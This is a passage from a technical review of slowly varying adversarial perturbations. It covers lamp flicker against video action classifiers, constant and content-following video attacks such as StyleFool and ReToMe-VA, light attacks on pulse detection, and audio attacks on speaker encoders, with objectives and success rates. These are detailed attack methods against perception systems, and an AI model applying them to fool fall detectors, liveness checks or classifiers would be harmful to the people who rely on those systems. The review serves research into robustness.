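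On the other hand, 42 percent is high for a pattern in random order, and shuffled flicker fools R3D more than half the time. An attacker who can make the picture flicker that strongly needs to know very little about the network, and the fooling ratios for the strongest attacks partly reflect general disruption of the picture. The computed perturbation's relative advantage is clearest at the lower limits, where it fools two to two and a half times as many videos as the shuffled version.

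All of these controls change as abruptly as their values allow. None is a slow random drift of the same size, so the experiment can't separate the benefit of optimising the pattern from the benefit of changing it quickly. Pony and colleagues also let red, green and blue vary independently throughout, so their results don't show how well changing brightness alone would work.

Transfer between networks should also be compared with random flicker. At the 20 percent limit, perturbations computed on one of the three 16-frame networks fooled the other two 56 to 75 percent of the time. The best random pattern for each network fooled it 42 to 58 percent of the time, so transfer added only 12 to 17 points. A perturbation computed on the network itself added 30 to 37 points over the random pattern, so a transferred one keeps a little under half of that advantage. At the 5 percent limit, the perturbation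 from R(2+1)D fooled MC3 18.4 percent of the time, about the same as random jumping (17.4 percent).

This is a fairly easy test of transfer, since the three networks have similar designs and the same training data. Pony and colleagues did not test transfer to or from I3D, because its input is a different size.

### How slow are the perturbations?

Dividing roughness by thickness removes the effect of size. For a pure oscillation, the ratio is the factor 2 sin(πf) from the previous section, so it can be converted to a frequency. At 25 frames a second, a ratio of 0.3 corresponds to about 1.2 Hz, 0.83 to 3.4 Hz and 1.0 to 4.2 Hz.

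For comparison, values drawn independently and uniformly between −a and a have an average size of a/2, and neighbouring values differ by 2a/3 on average, so the ratio of average difference to average size is 1.33. If each value is instead either −a or a, chosen independently with equal probability, the ratio is 1.0.

By this measure, the universal perturbation for I3D, at 1.01, is no smoother than random jumping, and the one for R3D is rougher still. The R3D perturbation's average size is 17.8 percent under a limit of 20 percent, so most of its values must lie close to one of the two limits, and it can only change much by jumping between them. Its average change of 25.5 percent per step means that it jumps at about two-thirds of the steps, compared with half for random jumping. The optimisation therefore produced rapid alternation despite the usual penalties on roughness.

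The smoothest universal perturbation is the version that works from any starting frame, with a ratio of 0.78. It still corresponds to an oscillation of about 3 Hz, much faster than the change in light when a cloud passes or a lamp warms up. The single-video perturbations are faint but similarly fast, with an average ratio of 0.83.

Slower perturbations do appear when the attacker asks for nothing else. The difficult juggling clip described earlier is one example, and a second clip, which was easier to attack, shows the same exchange on a smaller scale:

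| Clip | What the attack minimised | Thickness | Roughness | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difficult (juggling) | Size | 2.97% | 4.84% | 1.63 |
| Difficult (juggling) | Roughness | 7.45% | 2.20% | 0.30 |
| Easier | Size | 0.87% | 1.24% | 1.43 |
| Easier | Roughness | 1.66% | 0.60% | 0.36 |

In both clips, cutting roughness by slightly more than half made the perturbation about two to two and a half times as thick. Pony and colleagues judged the smoother juggling perturbation less noticeable although it was thicker, but they did not test this with viewers.

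They also ran ten attacks on one clip, gradually shifting the weight from size to roughness. All ten followed the same path until the label changed, then moved towards different combinations of size and roughness. For that clip at least, the attacker could choose the balance between the two after finding a perturbation that worked.

These runs are the best evidence that slow changes of light can fool a video classifier, but they used only two clips. The low ratios may overstate how slow the perturbations are. A strong constant tint with faint flicker on top would also give a low ratio, and the optimisation had no penalty on size to discourage one.

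The natural next experiment would be a universal attack with the same emphasis on smoothness. Measuring the fooling ratio as the roughness penalty is raised step by step would show how much less effective the attack becomes when its changes are slower. Pony and colleagues report universal results at only one setting of the penalties.

### A coloured lamp in a room

An attacker may be able to produce whole-frame flicker with a lamp. Pony and colleagues used an ordinary colour-changing LED bulb with a wireless connection. A camera filmed a person in the room, and a computer ran I3D twice a second on the most recent 90 frames.

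The researchers had to adapt the perturbation to the bulb. A bulb can't emit negative light, so they set the normal lighting to about half the bulb's maximum and varied it up and down from there. They calibrated the colours because the camera's red, green and blue channels did not match the bulb's. They also made the perturbation smoother than in the digital attack, since the bulb takes time to brighten and dim.

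In the first demonstration, the attacker knew the scene. Pony and colleagues filmed someone ironing under normal light, computed a perturbation that would work from any starting frame, and played it through the bulb during another ironing session, in which the person stood in a different place and wore different clothes. I3D classified the video as ironing before the attack, as drawing during it, and as ironing again afterwards.

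Both switches were delayed. When the bulb starts to flicker, nearly all of the 90 frames in the classifier's buffer still show the room under normal light, and replacing them all takes 3.6 seconds. The attacker therefore has to keep the light changing for several seconds, and the classifier may label a short action correctly before the attack takes effect.

In the second demonstration, the attacker knew neither the scene nor the action, so they played a universal perturbation. Pony and colleagues acknowledge that people can see this pattern, and suggest using it where nobody is watching or where an observer would notice the flicker without suspecting an attack.

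The lamp results consist of example videos and a plot of one run, with no success rate over repeated trials. The 93 percent figure for the universal attack comes from edited video files. The demonstrations show that the attack can work in a real room, but not how reliable it is across different rooms, distances or cameras.

A lamp doesn't quite reproduce the digital perturbation, which is one reason for caution. The digital attack adds the same amount to every pixel, while extra lamplight brightens a white wall much more than a black shirt and weakens with distance. A camera with automatic exposure might also correct part of a slow change in brightness before the classifier receives the video. The attack still worked in the ironing scene, despite any such differences.

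### Later tests of flicker on video

The nearest thing to an independent replication gave weaker results. Hwang, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Temporal Shuffling for Defending Deep Action Recognition Models against Adversarial Attacks*, ran the flickering attack on 1,900 Kinetics-400 videos that all of their networks had classified correctly. Subtracting the remaining accuracy from 100 gives these fooling ratios:

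| Network | Flickering attack | Iterated gradient attack, peak 1.6% |
|---|---|---|
| I3D | 70.7% | 99.7% |
| SlowFast | 63.9% | 97.7% |
| ir-CSN | 68.1% | 91.7% |
| X3D | 63.3% | 98.2% |

The gap between 70.7 percent here and the 100 percent that Pony and colleagues reached on single videos has several possible explanations. Hwang and colleagues used a different version of I3D, built on a residual network, that takes 32 frames where the original takes 90. This leaves the attacker 96 numbers to choose, about a third as many. They also don't state the thickness or roughness of their flicker, so their settings may simply have been more restrictive. (They used the attack to test a defence that shuffles frames, which worked fairly well against it.)

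The attack also worked on three networks that Pony and colleagues had not tried, but it fooled only about two-thirds of the videos. The iterated attack did better with changes of at most 4 brightness levels because it could adjust every pixel separately.

In *NetFlick*, Chang, Sheybani and colleagues (2023) used flicker to attack a neural network that compresses video by predicting each frame from earlier ones. They then passed the decompressed video to a hand-gesture classifier. They used the same thickness and roughness penalties as Pony and colleagues. With a separate perturbation for each video, they fooled three classifiers (SlowFast, TPN and I3D) 96.3 to 98.1 percent of the time. Universal perturbations computed on a different classifier from the one under attack succeeded 83.3 to 86.1 percent of the time.

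That is much better transfer than Pony and colleagues found, and between less similar networks. But there is no comparison with random flicker for the classifiers, so it isn't clear how much of the success came from the optimisation. The success rate counts misclassified videos, and the classifiers got about 10 percent wrong without any attack.

NetFlick's design also does little to favour slow changes. Part of its objective rewards making the video harder to compress, and a codec that predicts each frame from earlier ones compresses least well when the frames differ. The universal perturbation repeats every ten frames, so at 25 frames a second it can contain a constant tint but no variation slower than 2.5 Hz.

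Chang and colleagues also tried a smart bulb, but measured only its effect on compression. Video quality fell by up to 6.5 decibels and the amount of data rose by up to 1.6 times. Their high success rates against classifiers all come from digital attacks, so those results do not add to the evidence that a lamp can change the label a classifier assigns.

### Slow light against a pulse detector

The smoothest light perturbations with measured success rates come from a related task, estimating a person's heart rate from a video of their face. Blood absorbs light, so skin changes colour very slightly with each heartbeat, and heart-rate estimation systems detect that rhythm. In *Digital and Physical-World Attacks on Remote Pulse Detection*, Speth, Vance and colleagues (2021) tried to replace it with one they chose.

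The most relevant version of the attack added the same colour to the whole frame and varied it over time as a sine wave. The target rates ranged from 20 to 240 beats per minute, or 0.33 to 4 Hz. The videos ran at 90 frames a second, so the roughness-to-thickness ratio is only about 0.28 even at the fastest rate, and 0.07 at 60 beats per minute. The attack changed no pixel value by more than one brightness level out of 255.

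Speth and colleagues counted an attack as successful at any moment when the estimated heart rate was closer to the attacker's target than to the true rate. On videos of 11 people, the attack succeeded 99.9 percent of the time against RPNet, a neural network that estimates heart rate from video. When the attack could only add light, as a lamp would, its success rate fell to 92.9 percent.

A real LED under the chin gave mixed results in recordings of four people. Speth and colleagues aimed for 40, 120, 200 and 300 beats per minute, and tested two older formula-based methods besides RPNet:

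| Method | Success with a real LED | Average error against true heart rate |
|---|---|---|
| RPNet | 29.8% | 26.9 beats per minute |
| POS | 93.0% | 102.8 beats per minute |
| CHROM | 5.9% | 2.7 beats per minute |

RPNet resisted the slowest light, at 40 beats per minute, and the fastest, but often failed at the two rates in between. The fastest rate lies outside the normal range of human heart rates, which lowers the overall figure. Distance also affected the results, because the single LED was weak compared with the room lighting. Much of CHROM's resistance probably came from a filter that removes rhythms outside 42 to 240 beats per minute. Without that filter, CHROM's average error rose to 86 beats per minute.

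The experiment shows that very faint, slow changes of light can control a neural network that processes video, but it is weak evidence about action classifiers. A pulse detector is designed to detect small periodic changes in colour, and the attack imitates those changes. There is no comparable reason to expect an action classifier to respond to a slow change in colour.

Some face recognition systems check for a pulse to classify a face as living or a mask. Speth and colleagues lit a 3D-printed mask with their LED, and RPNet's pulse estimate stayed within 2 beats per minute of their target throughout. They did not test a complete system that decides whether a face is real.

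*Imperceptible Physical Attack against Face Recognition Systems via LED Illumination Modulation* (2023) describes another family of light attacks on face recognition, which use a lamp that switches on and off too fast for people to see. Many cameras record an image line by line, so some lines catch the lamp while it is on and others while it is off. The image then contains dark bands that nobody in the room can see, as *State-of-the-art optical-based physical adversarial attacks for deep learning computer vision systems* (2023) explains. These attacks need fast flicker because a slow change of light would produce no bands.

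### Transformers and video-language models

The main flicker experiments tested convolutional networks, which apply small filters across space and time. Many newer video classifiers are transformers, which compare distant parts of a clip directly. There is very little evidence on how transformers respond to flicker, and apparently no published fooling ratio for perturbations that are both slow and uniform across the frame.

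One study has run the flickering attack on a transformer. *Multimodal Attack Detection for Action Recognition Models* (2024) attacked four action classifiers, including the transformer MViT, to compare methods for detecting attacks. Flicker was the hardest attack to detect, with an average detection score of 0.581, where 0.5 is chance. That score doesn't measure how often flicker changed the label, and a perturbation could be hard to detect because it has little effect on the network.

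Plinskiy, Gushchin and colleagues (2026) collected 30 video classifiers and 14 attacks in *VCR-Bench*, the largest recent comparison, but did not include the flickering attack. Averaged over the attacks they ran, success rates were 66 percent for TimeSformer, 62 percent for Video Swin and 69 percent for VideoMAE, all of them transformers. The rate was 77 percent for R(2+1)D, which Pony and colleagues also attacked.

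So transformers are clearly vulnerable to adversarial perturbations in general. Plinskiy and colleagues suggest that how a network combines evidence across frames matters more for robustness than whether it is convolutional or a transformer. If they are right, results for flicker could vary widely between networks, since flicker acts almost entirely through differences between frames. However, their comparison used only 100 videos and did not isolate that factor.

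Lighting attacks have been studied less on video-language models, which answer questions about a video in words, than on video classifiers. Work on lighting has concentrated on still images. *When Lighting Deceives* (2025) optimises the illumination of an image to mislead a vision-language model, and *Challenging Vision-Language Models with Physically Deployable Multimodal Semantic Lighting Attacks* (2026) adds a triangular patch of light that an attacker could project onto a scene. Neither attack changes the light over time.

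Existing attacks on video-language models alter the frames in other ways. *CAVALRY-V* (2025) trains a network to generate the perturbations and reports that they follow the movement in the video. *Transferable Spatial Temporal Coherence Adversarial Attack on Black-Box Vision Language Models* (2026) attacks driving models by disrupting the relations between frames, and describes attacks on temporal consistency as an open research problem.

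Results from the older networks may not apply to newer systems, partly because newer systems sample video differently. I3D received consecutive frames, whereas many transformers and video-language models take a small number of frames spread across a much longer recording, so a change that looks gradual to a viewer can be abrupt between the frames the model receives. If a model takes one frame every two seconds, a lamp that brightens for two seconds and dims for the next two can alternate between bright and dark in the model's input. Slow changes in light might therefore work better against such models than the I3D results suggest, and an attacker could try them with an ordinary dimmer.

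## Can an attack be constant, or follow the content of the video?

The slowest perturbation is one that never changes, which for whole-frame flicker would be a fixed tint. An attacker who can edit individual pixels can also lay one detailed pattern over every frame, or alter the objects in the scene so that the change moves with them. A constant pattern has fooled an older video classifier on most clips of a chosen activity. Changes that follow the content have fooled newer classifiers as well, but the underlying perturbation is generally not smooth.

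### Attacking a live stream

The constant pattern comes from research on live video. *Stealthy Adversarial Perturbations Against Real-Time Video Classification Systems* (Li, Neupane and colleagues, 2019) describes an attack on C3D, the 16-frame network from the earlier discussion of misaligned clips. The scenario is a system that detects falls in a care home. The attacker knows the network and its training data and can add a perturbation to the video feed, but doesn't know when somebody will fall. The perturbation therefore has to run all the time without changing the labels for other activities, because a stream of absurd labels would alert the staff.

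To get both effects, Li and colleagues minimised

λ · Σ −log(1 − Q(x + δ)) + Σ −log Q(x + δ)

Q is the probability that C3D gives to the correct label. The first sum covers clips of the target activity and falls as their correct label becomes less probable. The second covers all other clips and falls as their correct label becomes more probable. A generator network learned to turn 100 random numbers into a 16-frame perturbation that minimises this total, with every value capped at 10 brightness levels, about 4 percent of the range. Including the second sum raised the share of other clips that C3D labelled correctly from 45 to 88 percent, and the attack on the target activity worked just as well.

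Those results assume that each perturbation starts on the first frame of a clip. On a live stream, the attacker may not know where the clips start, and even knowing would not be enough. Live classifiers usually advance by less than a full clip at a time, so each frame belongs to several clips. If the classifier advances 8 frames at a time, the ninth frame of one clip is also the first frame of the next. An ordinary perturbation has different values for those two positions, and the attacker can add only one of them to the shared frame.

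Li and colleagues also found that training on clips cut at every possible point doesn't solve the problem, because the video's starting point varies but the perturbation always begins with its own first frame. On one clip of a person applying lipstick, the ordinary perturbation fooled C3D at only 4 of the 16 possible offsets, all within two frames of the intended start. A circular perturbation, trained to work at every shift, succeeded at all 16.

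The table gives results for three target activities. One, applying lipstick, comes from UCF101, a collection of YouTube clips of 101 human actions. The other two are hand gestures from Jester, which has 27 kinds. The figures for the ordinary and circular perturbations are averages over all offsets.

| Target activity | Perturbation | Target clips mislabelled | Other clips labelled correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
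| Applying lipstick | None | 4.5% | 91.8% |
| | Ordinary | 68.3% | 84.2% |
| | Circular | 84.0% | 87.5% |
| | Constant | 87.6% | 83.4% |
| Sliding hand right | None | 12.9% | 90.4% |
| | Ordinary | 52.4% | 82.4% |
| | Circular | 85.1% | 81.0% |
| | Constant | 84.6% | 80.0% |
| Shaking hand | None | 6.3% | 89.9% |
| | Ordinary | 57.8% | no clear figure |
| | Circular | 79.0% | 57.8% (uncertain) |
| | Constant | 70.9% | 54.8% |

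A few of these numbers are uncertain. Li and colleagues give the two circular results for lipstick in opposite orders in two places, though the constant pattern comes within about four points either way. For shaking hand, they give 57.78 percent both for the ordinary perturbation's success and for the circular one's effect on other gestures, so one of the two may be a mistake. The 2018 preprint, *Adversarial Perturbations Against Real-Time Video Classification Systems*, reports that C3D's accuracy on unaltered UCF101 clips is 96.1 percent. If that is right, the perturbations did more harm to the other activities than the table suggests.

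### One pattern on every frame

Li and colleagues tried a constant pattern because their circular perturbation for UCF101 already looked nearly the same in every frame, even though the objective did not penalise change over time. This is probably because the perturbation had to work at every offset. Each of its frames could land anywhere in the clip, so there was little benefit in making neighbouring frames different. The flickering attack is consistent with this explanation, since its least rough universal perturbation was the one trained for any starting frame. But Li and colleagues judged the similarity from pictures and did not report roughness.

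In the constant version, the generator produces a single frame, which the attacker copies 16 times, so there are about 38,000 numbers to choose instead of 600,000. For lipstick and for sliding the hand right, the constant pattern did about as well as the circular one. It also needed no training at different shifts, because shifting it changes nothing.

Li and colleagues did not compare the pattern with random noise of the same size, but the results on other activities serve as a partial control. In the lipstick attack, C3D still labelled 83 percent of the other clips correctly under the same pattern, so general damage to the picture can't explain why it mislabelled 88 percent of the lipstick clips. The evidence is weaker for shaking hand, where the constant pattern fooled C3D on 71 percent of the target clips but also left 45 percent of the other gestures mislabelled, compared with 10 percent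 without an attack. An operator would probably notice so many errors.

A constant pattern probably works on UCF101 because many of its actions can be recognised from a single frame. For example, a close-up of a face and a lipstick is enough to guess the activity, and altering how that frame looks can change the guess. The gestures in Jester depend more on movement, and the circular perturbations for that dataset changed more visibly from frame to frame.

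In their conference slides, Li and colleagues add that the constant pattern pushes a clip towards the most similar activity. Jester includes a gesture close to sliding a hand right, which is sliding two fingers right, but none close to shaking a hand. That would explain the difference between the two gestures, although two gestures are little evidence.

All of these were white-box attacks on C3D, so they don't show whether a constant pattern transfers to other networks. Li and colleagues also suggest putting the pattern on a transparent foil attached to the camera lens, but they didn't try it. An object that close to a lens is usually far out of focus, so fine detail would probably blur away.

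### Changes that move with the scene

A constant pattern has zero roughness, but it can still be visible when something moves behind it. Suppose an attacker alternately lightens and darkens the pixel columns of a shirt by 6 levels, and the wearer moves sideways by one pixel per frame. If the stripes stay fixed on the screen, δ is constant, but each point on the shirt switches between lighter and darker from one frame to the next. If the stripes move with the shirt, the viewer sees a faintly striped shirt, but δ at a fixed pixel alternates between 6 and −6, which is as rough as a perturbation of that size can be.

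Attacks that follow the content therefore measure change along the motion in the scene. Cao, Xiao and colleagues (2022), in *StyleFool*, do this with a temporal loss:

(1/HWC) · Oᵢ₊₁ · ‖xᵢ₊₁ − W(xᵢ)‖²

Here xᵢ is frame i of the altered video, and H, W and C in the fraction are its height, width and number of colour channels. The function W(xᵢ) shifts each part of frame i to where the optical flow places it in the next frame. O masks areas that can't be meaningfully compared, such as background that a moving person has just uncovered. The loss is zero for the stripes that move with the shirt and large for the stripes fixed on the screen. Roughness ranks them the other way round, and the two measures agree only where the scene is still.

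StyleFool is a black-box attack that sees only the network's top label and its confidence score. It has three stages:

1. Choose a style image. The attack reduces the video's first frame to three main colours and looks for an image with similar ones. If the attacker wants a particular wrong label, the image should also score highly for that label when repeated as a still video.
2. Restyle the video. The attack gives it the colours and textures of the style image while keeping its objects recognisable. The temporal loss, together with a penalty on roughness in space, keeps the new look steady.
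3. Add a small perturbation. If the restyled video doesn't yet get a suitable label, the attack queries the network repeatedly and adjusts pixels by up to 5 percent of their range.

In the third stage, the attacker has to estimate the gradient from the network's scores. They add a random noise pattern u to the video, subtract the same pattern, and compare the two results:

g ≈ (1/nσ) · Σ uᵢ · [L(x + σuᵢ) − L(x − σuᵢ)]

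L is the attack's loss, σ sets the strength of the noise, and n is 64, which gives 32 pairs. Patterns that change the loss more have more weight in the estimate. The noise is independent from pixel to pixel and from frame to frame, so this stage does not make the perturbation gradual.

*ReToMe-VA* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2024) edits the video with Stable Diffusion, a model that generates images by removing noise in steps. It first runs the process backwards, which turns each frame into a partly noisy internal representation. As the model removes the noise again, the attack adjusts the representation to increase a classifier's loss on the finished frame, using full access to that classifier.

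The early steps determine the layout of an image, so the attack intervenes only in the last 5 of the 20 steps. It makes 4 adjustments in the first of these 5 and 12 in the last, for 40 in total. A second loss keeps the model's attention maps, which strongly influence the image's structure, close to those of the original frame.

If the model edited each frame separately, the same sleeve might get a different texture in each one. Stable Diffusion represents a frame as tokens, each covering a small patch, and its self-attention layers compare the tokens with one another. To avoid inconsistent edits, Gao and colleagues match tokens in some frames to similar tokens in the others, and merge half of the tokens they are trying to match. They repeat this on the frames they matched against until only one frame remains. The layer then processes the merged tokens together and copies each result back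 to every patch it came from, so matching patches receive the same edit. Merging also lets the gradient for one frame include information from other frames, which they expected to improve transfer.

### Query cost and transfer

StyleFool fooled C3D and I3D on every video tested, 100 from UCF101 and 100 from HMDB-51, a collection of film and web clips showing 51 human actions. To show what restyling contributes, the table compares StyleFool's average number of queries per video with that of a similar query attack that skips the first two stages. An attack failed if it needed more than 300,000 queries.

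| Network and dataset | Untargeted, restyled | Untargeted, noise only | Targeted, restyled | Targeted, noise only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C3D, UCF101 | 3,811 | 24,202 | 65,066 | over 209,847 |
| C3D, HMDB-51 | 1,526 | 6,631 | 35,232 | over 96,563 |
| I3D, UCF101 | 6,643 | 25,187 | 30,876 | over 91,495 |
| I3D, HMDB-51 | 2,013 | 7,234 | 23,556 | 64,047 |

Restyling cuts the number of queries by about 60 to 85 percent. The noise-only attack also succeeded on every video when any wrong label would do, but it succeeded on only 62 percent when it targeted a specific wrong label against C3D on UCF101. Even with restyling, a targeted attack takes tens of thousands of queries, which the owner of an online service might well notice.

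The saving comes with a much larger change to the video. Cao and colleagues report the peak signal-to-noise ratio, a standard measure of the difference between the original and altered frames. Their averages correspond to a typical change of about 30 to 40 brightness levels out of 255 for untargeted attacks and 45 to 60 for targeted ones. The noise-only attack changes pixels by about 8 levels in the untargeted case. StyleFool deliberately sets no limit on the size of the change, because Cao and colleagues reason that people will accept a change of style that looks natural.

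In the untargeted attack, more than half of the restyled UCF101 videos fooled C3D before Cao and colleagues added any noise. Some of these may have been ordinary mistakes, since C3D mislabels about 15 percent of unaltered UCF101 videos. The choice of style image mattered less than one might expect. In a smaller test on UCF101, untargeted attacks needed an average of 2,837 queries with a random style image and 2,228 with one of matching colours.

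ReToMe-VA relies on transfer, so it doesn't need to query the target network. Gao and colleagues tested it on 400 Kinetics-400 videos, one per action, that nine classifiers had all labelled correctly. When the attack had full access to a network, it succeeded 96.5 to 100 percent of the time.

The next table shows how often the altered videos fooled other networks. It compares ReToMe-VA with ACA, an older attack that also uses a diffusion model but edits each frame separately. The averages are calculated from the published rates and leave out the network used to compute the attack.

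| Attack computed on | Convolutional targets: ReToMe-VA | Convolutional targets: ACA | Transformer targets: ReToMe-VA | Transformer targets: ACA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow-50 (convolutional) | 76.6% | 47.8% | 32.6% | 27.1% |
| TPN-50 (convolutional) | 63.4% | 44.4% | 25.2% | 26.8% |
| VTN (transformer) | 30.6% | 35.6% | 69.0% | 34.3% |
| Motionformer (transformer) | 46.3% | 34.1% | 82.0% | 31.3% |

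ReToMe-VA does far better than ACA when both networks are of the same type. When the types differ, it does better in two rows and worse in two, so sharing information across frames doesn't clearly help there. Editing with a diffusion model may matter more. Temporal Translation limits the size of δ and optimises it over shifted copies of the clip. When computed on Slow-50, it matched ReToMe-VA on convolutional targets, with 77 percent, but reached only 7 percent on transformers.

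The comparison does not include video that has gone through the diffusion model without an attack, which would be a useful control because the editing itself may cause some of the errors. ACA fooled R(2+1)D 66 to 69 percent of the time whichever of these four networks it was computed on, as one would expect if that classifier handles any edited frames badly.

### Consistent videos and smooth perturbations

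Gao and colleagues measured consistency over time with four scores from VBench, a set of tests for generated video. Higher scores are better. ReToMe-VA scored 88.0 percent for keeping the subject's appearance steady, against 75.7 percent for ACA. The gaps were smaller on two of the other scores, smooth motion (95.6 against 94.1 percent) and absence of flicker (93.8 against 92.0 percent). Gao and colleagues also shifted each frame along the optical flow and compared it with the next frame, much as StyleFool's temporal loss does. The mean squared error was 58.7 for ReToMe-VA and 69.0 for ACA.

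These scores are hard to interpret without the same figures for the unaltered videos, which Gao and colleagues don't give. The flicker score depends on the average difference between neighbouring frames, so ordinary movement lowers it too. A simpler attack called tAdv, which changes the textures in each frame without linking the frames, scored about the same as ReToMe-VA on all five measures. Sharing tokens may therefore mainly repair inconsistencies that diffusion editing introduces. But tAdv transferred less well to other networks. When computed on Slow-50, it fooled them 11 percent of the time on average, compared with 55 percent for ReToMe-VA.

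The evidence on StyleFool's consistency is indirect. Cao and colleagues ran a detector that looks for inconsistency between frames, and it did little better than chance. They acknowledge that the query stage produces an irregular perturbation. Adding the temporal loss to that stage might make the videos more consistent, but they expect it would take more queries.

Of these perturbations, only the constant pattern is certainly smooth by this report's definition. The circular perturbation for UCF101 is probably close to smooth, while those for Jester change more over time. StyleFool and ReToMe-VA aim for temporally consistent videos, which generally requires δ to change at each fixed pixel where textured objects move. Where the scene is still, a consistent edit gives a nearly constant δ, but StyleFool's added noise can make δ irregular even there.

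## Do slowly changing perturbations fool audio classifiers?

Slowly changing perturbations can mislead some networks that process sound, but the clearest evidence is a single experiment on networks that represent voices. Researchers have also fooled classifiers of everyday sounds, but without trying to keep the perturbations slow. "Slow" has two meanings in sound, and a perturbation can be slow in one sense and very fast in the other.

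### Two meanings of slow

A waveform that changes little from one sample to the next is a low-pitched sound, so a first-difference penalty on the waveform pushes the perturbation toward low frequencies. At 16,000 samples a second, the squared penalty is about 1,300 times as large for a 4,000 Hz tone as for a 100 Hz tone of equal amplitude.

Attacks at low frequencies may work poorly, because a perturbation that the penalty pushes low enough may never reach the network. Some classifiers set a lower cut-off frequency for their spectrograms and ignore everything below it. Phone lines and small loudspeakers also lose deep sounds.

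In the other sense, a sound changes slowly if its loudness and mix of frequencies do. A steady 4,000 Hz whistle doesn't change at all in this sense, even though it is rough from sample to sample. A 100 Hz hum that starts and stops ten times a second is nearly smooth from sample to sample, but listeners hear abrupt changes. Xu's penalty on differences between spectrogram frames limits changes in loudness and frequency mix while letting the attacker use any pitch.

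Xu's tool against voice cloning spaces its frames 16 milliseconds apart, or about 60 per second. Speech moves to a new syllable several times a second, or roughly every dozen frames, so a perturbation that takes a full second to change is slow compared with speech, whatever its pitch.

### Sounds, voices and words

"Audio classifier" covers several tasks, and an attack that works on one may fail on another. Two of the attacks below target sound classifiers in the ordinary sense. In *Mirage Fools the Ear, Mute Hides the Truth*, Su, Jin and colleagues (2025) attacked sound event detectors, which list the sounds in a recording and when each starts and stops. In *Universal Adversarial Audio Perturbations*, Abdoli, Hafemann and colleagues (2019) attacked networks that label environmental sounds or speech from the raw waveform.

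*FOOLHD* (Shamsabadi, Teixeira and colleagues, 2020) attacked a network that identifies which of 250 people is speaking. Xu's tool, Silence-the-Mimic, attacks speaker encoders, which voice-cloning systems use to turn a recording into an embedding (a list of numbers that describes the voice). Encoders don't output labels, so Xu measured success indirectly, by the share of cloned recordings that a separate speaker verification system rejects.

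*SMACK* (Yu, Chang and colleagues, 2023) attacked both speaker recognition and speech recognition. *SOUNDBREAK* (Hussain, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) attacked models that answer questions about a video and its soundtrack, then tested the same perturbations on a speech recogniser.

| Attack | Task and model | Success rate | Quality | What limits change over time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Su and colleagues | Sound event detection: CRNN, ATST-SED | 81.8%, 91.8% | SNR 20.2, 13.6 dB | Nothing within the attacked seconds |
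| Abdoli and colleagues | Sound and speech classification: one-dimensional convolutional networks | Over 83% untargeted, over 85% targeted | The objective minimises loudness | Nothing |
| Shamsabadi and colleagues | Speaker identification: x-vector network | 99.6% | PESQ 4.37 | Nothing |
| Xu | Speaker encoders: FreeVC, QuickVC | 94.4–99.6% of clones rejected | Predicted rating 3.80, 3.64 | Penalty on change between spectrogram frames |
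| Yu and colleagues | Speaker recognition: GMM-UBM, ivector-PLDA | 99.2% | Predicted rating 3.37 | Only the manner of speaking may change |
| Yu and colleagues | Speech recognition: five systems | 84.9% | Predicted rating 3.31 | Only the manner of speaking may change |
| Hussain and colleagues | Questions about video: VideoLLaMA2 | 89.1% (one objective), 96.0% (all six) | SNR −1.8, −6.2 dB | Nothing, but the attack starts from a bell sound |

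Software computes all the quality scores. The predicted rating estimates the score listeners would give on a scale from 1 to 5, and PESQ scores altered speech against the original on a similar scale. The signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) compares the recording's energy with the perturbation's. At 20 decibels the perturbation has 1 percent of the recording's energy, and at 0 decibels the two are equal.

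The success rates aren't comparable either, because the papers define success differently. Su and colleagues count the moments in the target seconds when the detector's output changed as intended. Yu and colleagues count a speech attack only if the transcript exactly matches the attacker's chosen phrase, which is much harder than causing just any mistake.

### Removing a smoothness penalty

Only Silence-the-Mimic, among these attacks, has a smoothness penalty, and Xu also tested the attack without it. The experiments used 500 recordings from 100 speakers and full access to each encoder. The attack pushes the embedding towards that of a different real speaker, the fifth most distant in a bank of 100. Three verification systems then checked the cloned speech, and the table gives the range of their rejection rates. A higher noisiness score means cleaner sound.

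| Cloning system | Smoothness penalty | Clones rejected | Predicted rating | Noisiness score | PESQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FreeVC | Yes | 94.4–98.8% | 3.80 | 3.82 | 2.86 |
| FreeVC | No | 95.8–99.6% | 2.74 | 3.04 | 2.34 |
| QuickVC | Yes | 98.8–99.6% | 3.64 | 3.67 | 2.59 |
| QuickVC | No | 98.2–99.8% | 2.83 | 3.00 | 2.24 |

The penalty lowers protection by at most 1.4 points with any verifier, and raises the predicted rating by about a full point on FreeVC and 0.8 on QuickVC. Xu describes the noise produced without the penalty as abruptly varying, with noticeable artefacts. In the main comparison on FreeVC and QuickVC, Silence-the-Mimic has a higher predicted rating than AntiFake and VoiceGuard, two older tools that perturb the waveform directly. Without the penalty, its rating would be lower than both of theirs, although its noisiness score would still be better.

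The test can't quite show how much smoothness weakens the attack, although the effect looks small. Nearly every clone failed verification both with and without the penalty, so even a noticeably weaker perturbation might have kept the rejection rate near 100 percent. A harder target would have been more informative, but Xu did not use the penalty against TriAAN-VC, a cloning system on which the tool reached only 43 to 68 percent.

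The penalty may have made the perturbation smaller as well as smoother, and Xu doesn't report the size or roughness of either version. Both have the same limit at each time and frequency, but one may stay much further below it. Some of the improvement in quality could come from a quieter perturbation.

For these reasons the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of slowness, although it comes closer than the tests of the other attacks here. It compares one penalty strength with no penalty, and doesn't vary the perturbation's speed while holding its size fixed.

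The attack's target affects quality about as much as the smoothness penalty does. In a separate test, Xu had the attack push the embedding away from the original speaker without aiming for another one. The predicted rating fell to 3.38 on FreeVC and 3.42 on QuickVC, a smaller drop than when the penalty was removed. But noisiness and PESQ worsened slightly more than they did without the penalty.

Slow perturbations may work well on voices because a speaker's identity stays the same throughout a recording, and networks that represent it usually combine evidence from all the frames. The network that Shamsabadi and colleagues attacked computes weighted statistics over time before it classifies the recording. A small, constant change to the balance of frequencies shifts every frame in a similar direction, and averaging preserves that shift. Averaging would partly cancel a perturbation that kept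 reversing, unless the attacker had tuned it to the speech. This explanation fits Xu's result, but Xu didn't test it.

The tool also has some effect on ElevenLabs, a closed commercial service that Xu could not inspect. Perturbations computed on three other cloning models led verifiers to reject 71.5 percent of ElevenLabs clones, with a predicted rating of 3.37. AntiFake reached 81.8 percent, but with a rating of only 2.30. Xu reports using the smoothness penalty only for FreeVC and QuickVC, so the ElevenLabs result may not involve smooth perturbations.

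### Changing how a sentence is spoken

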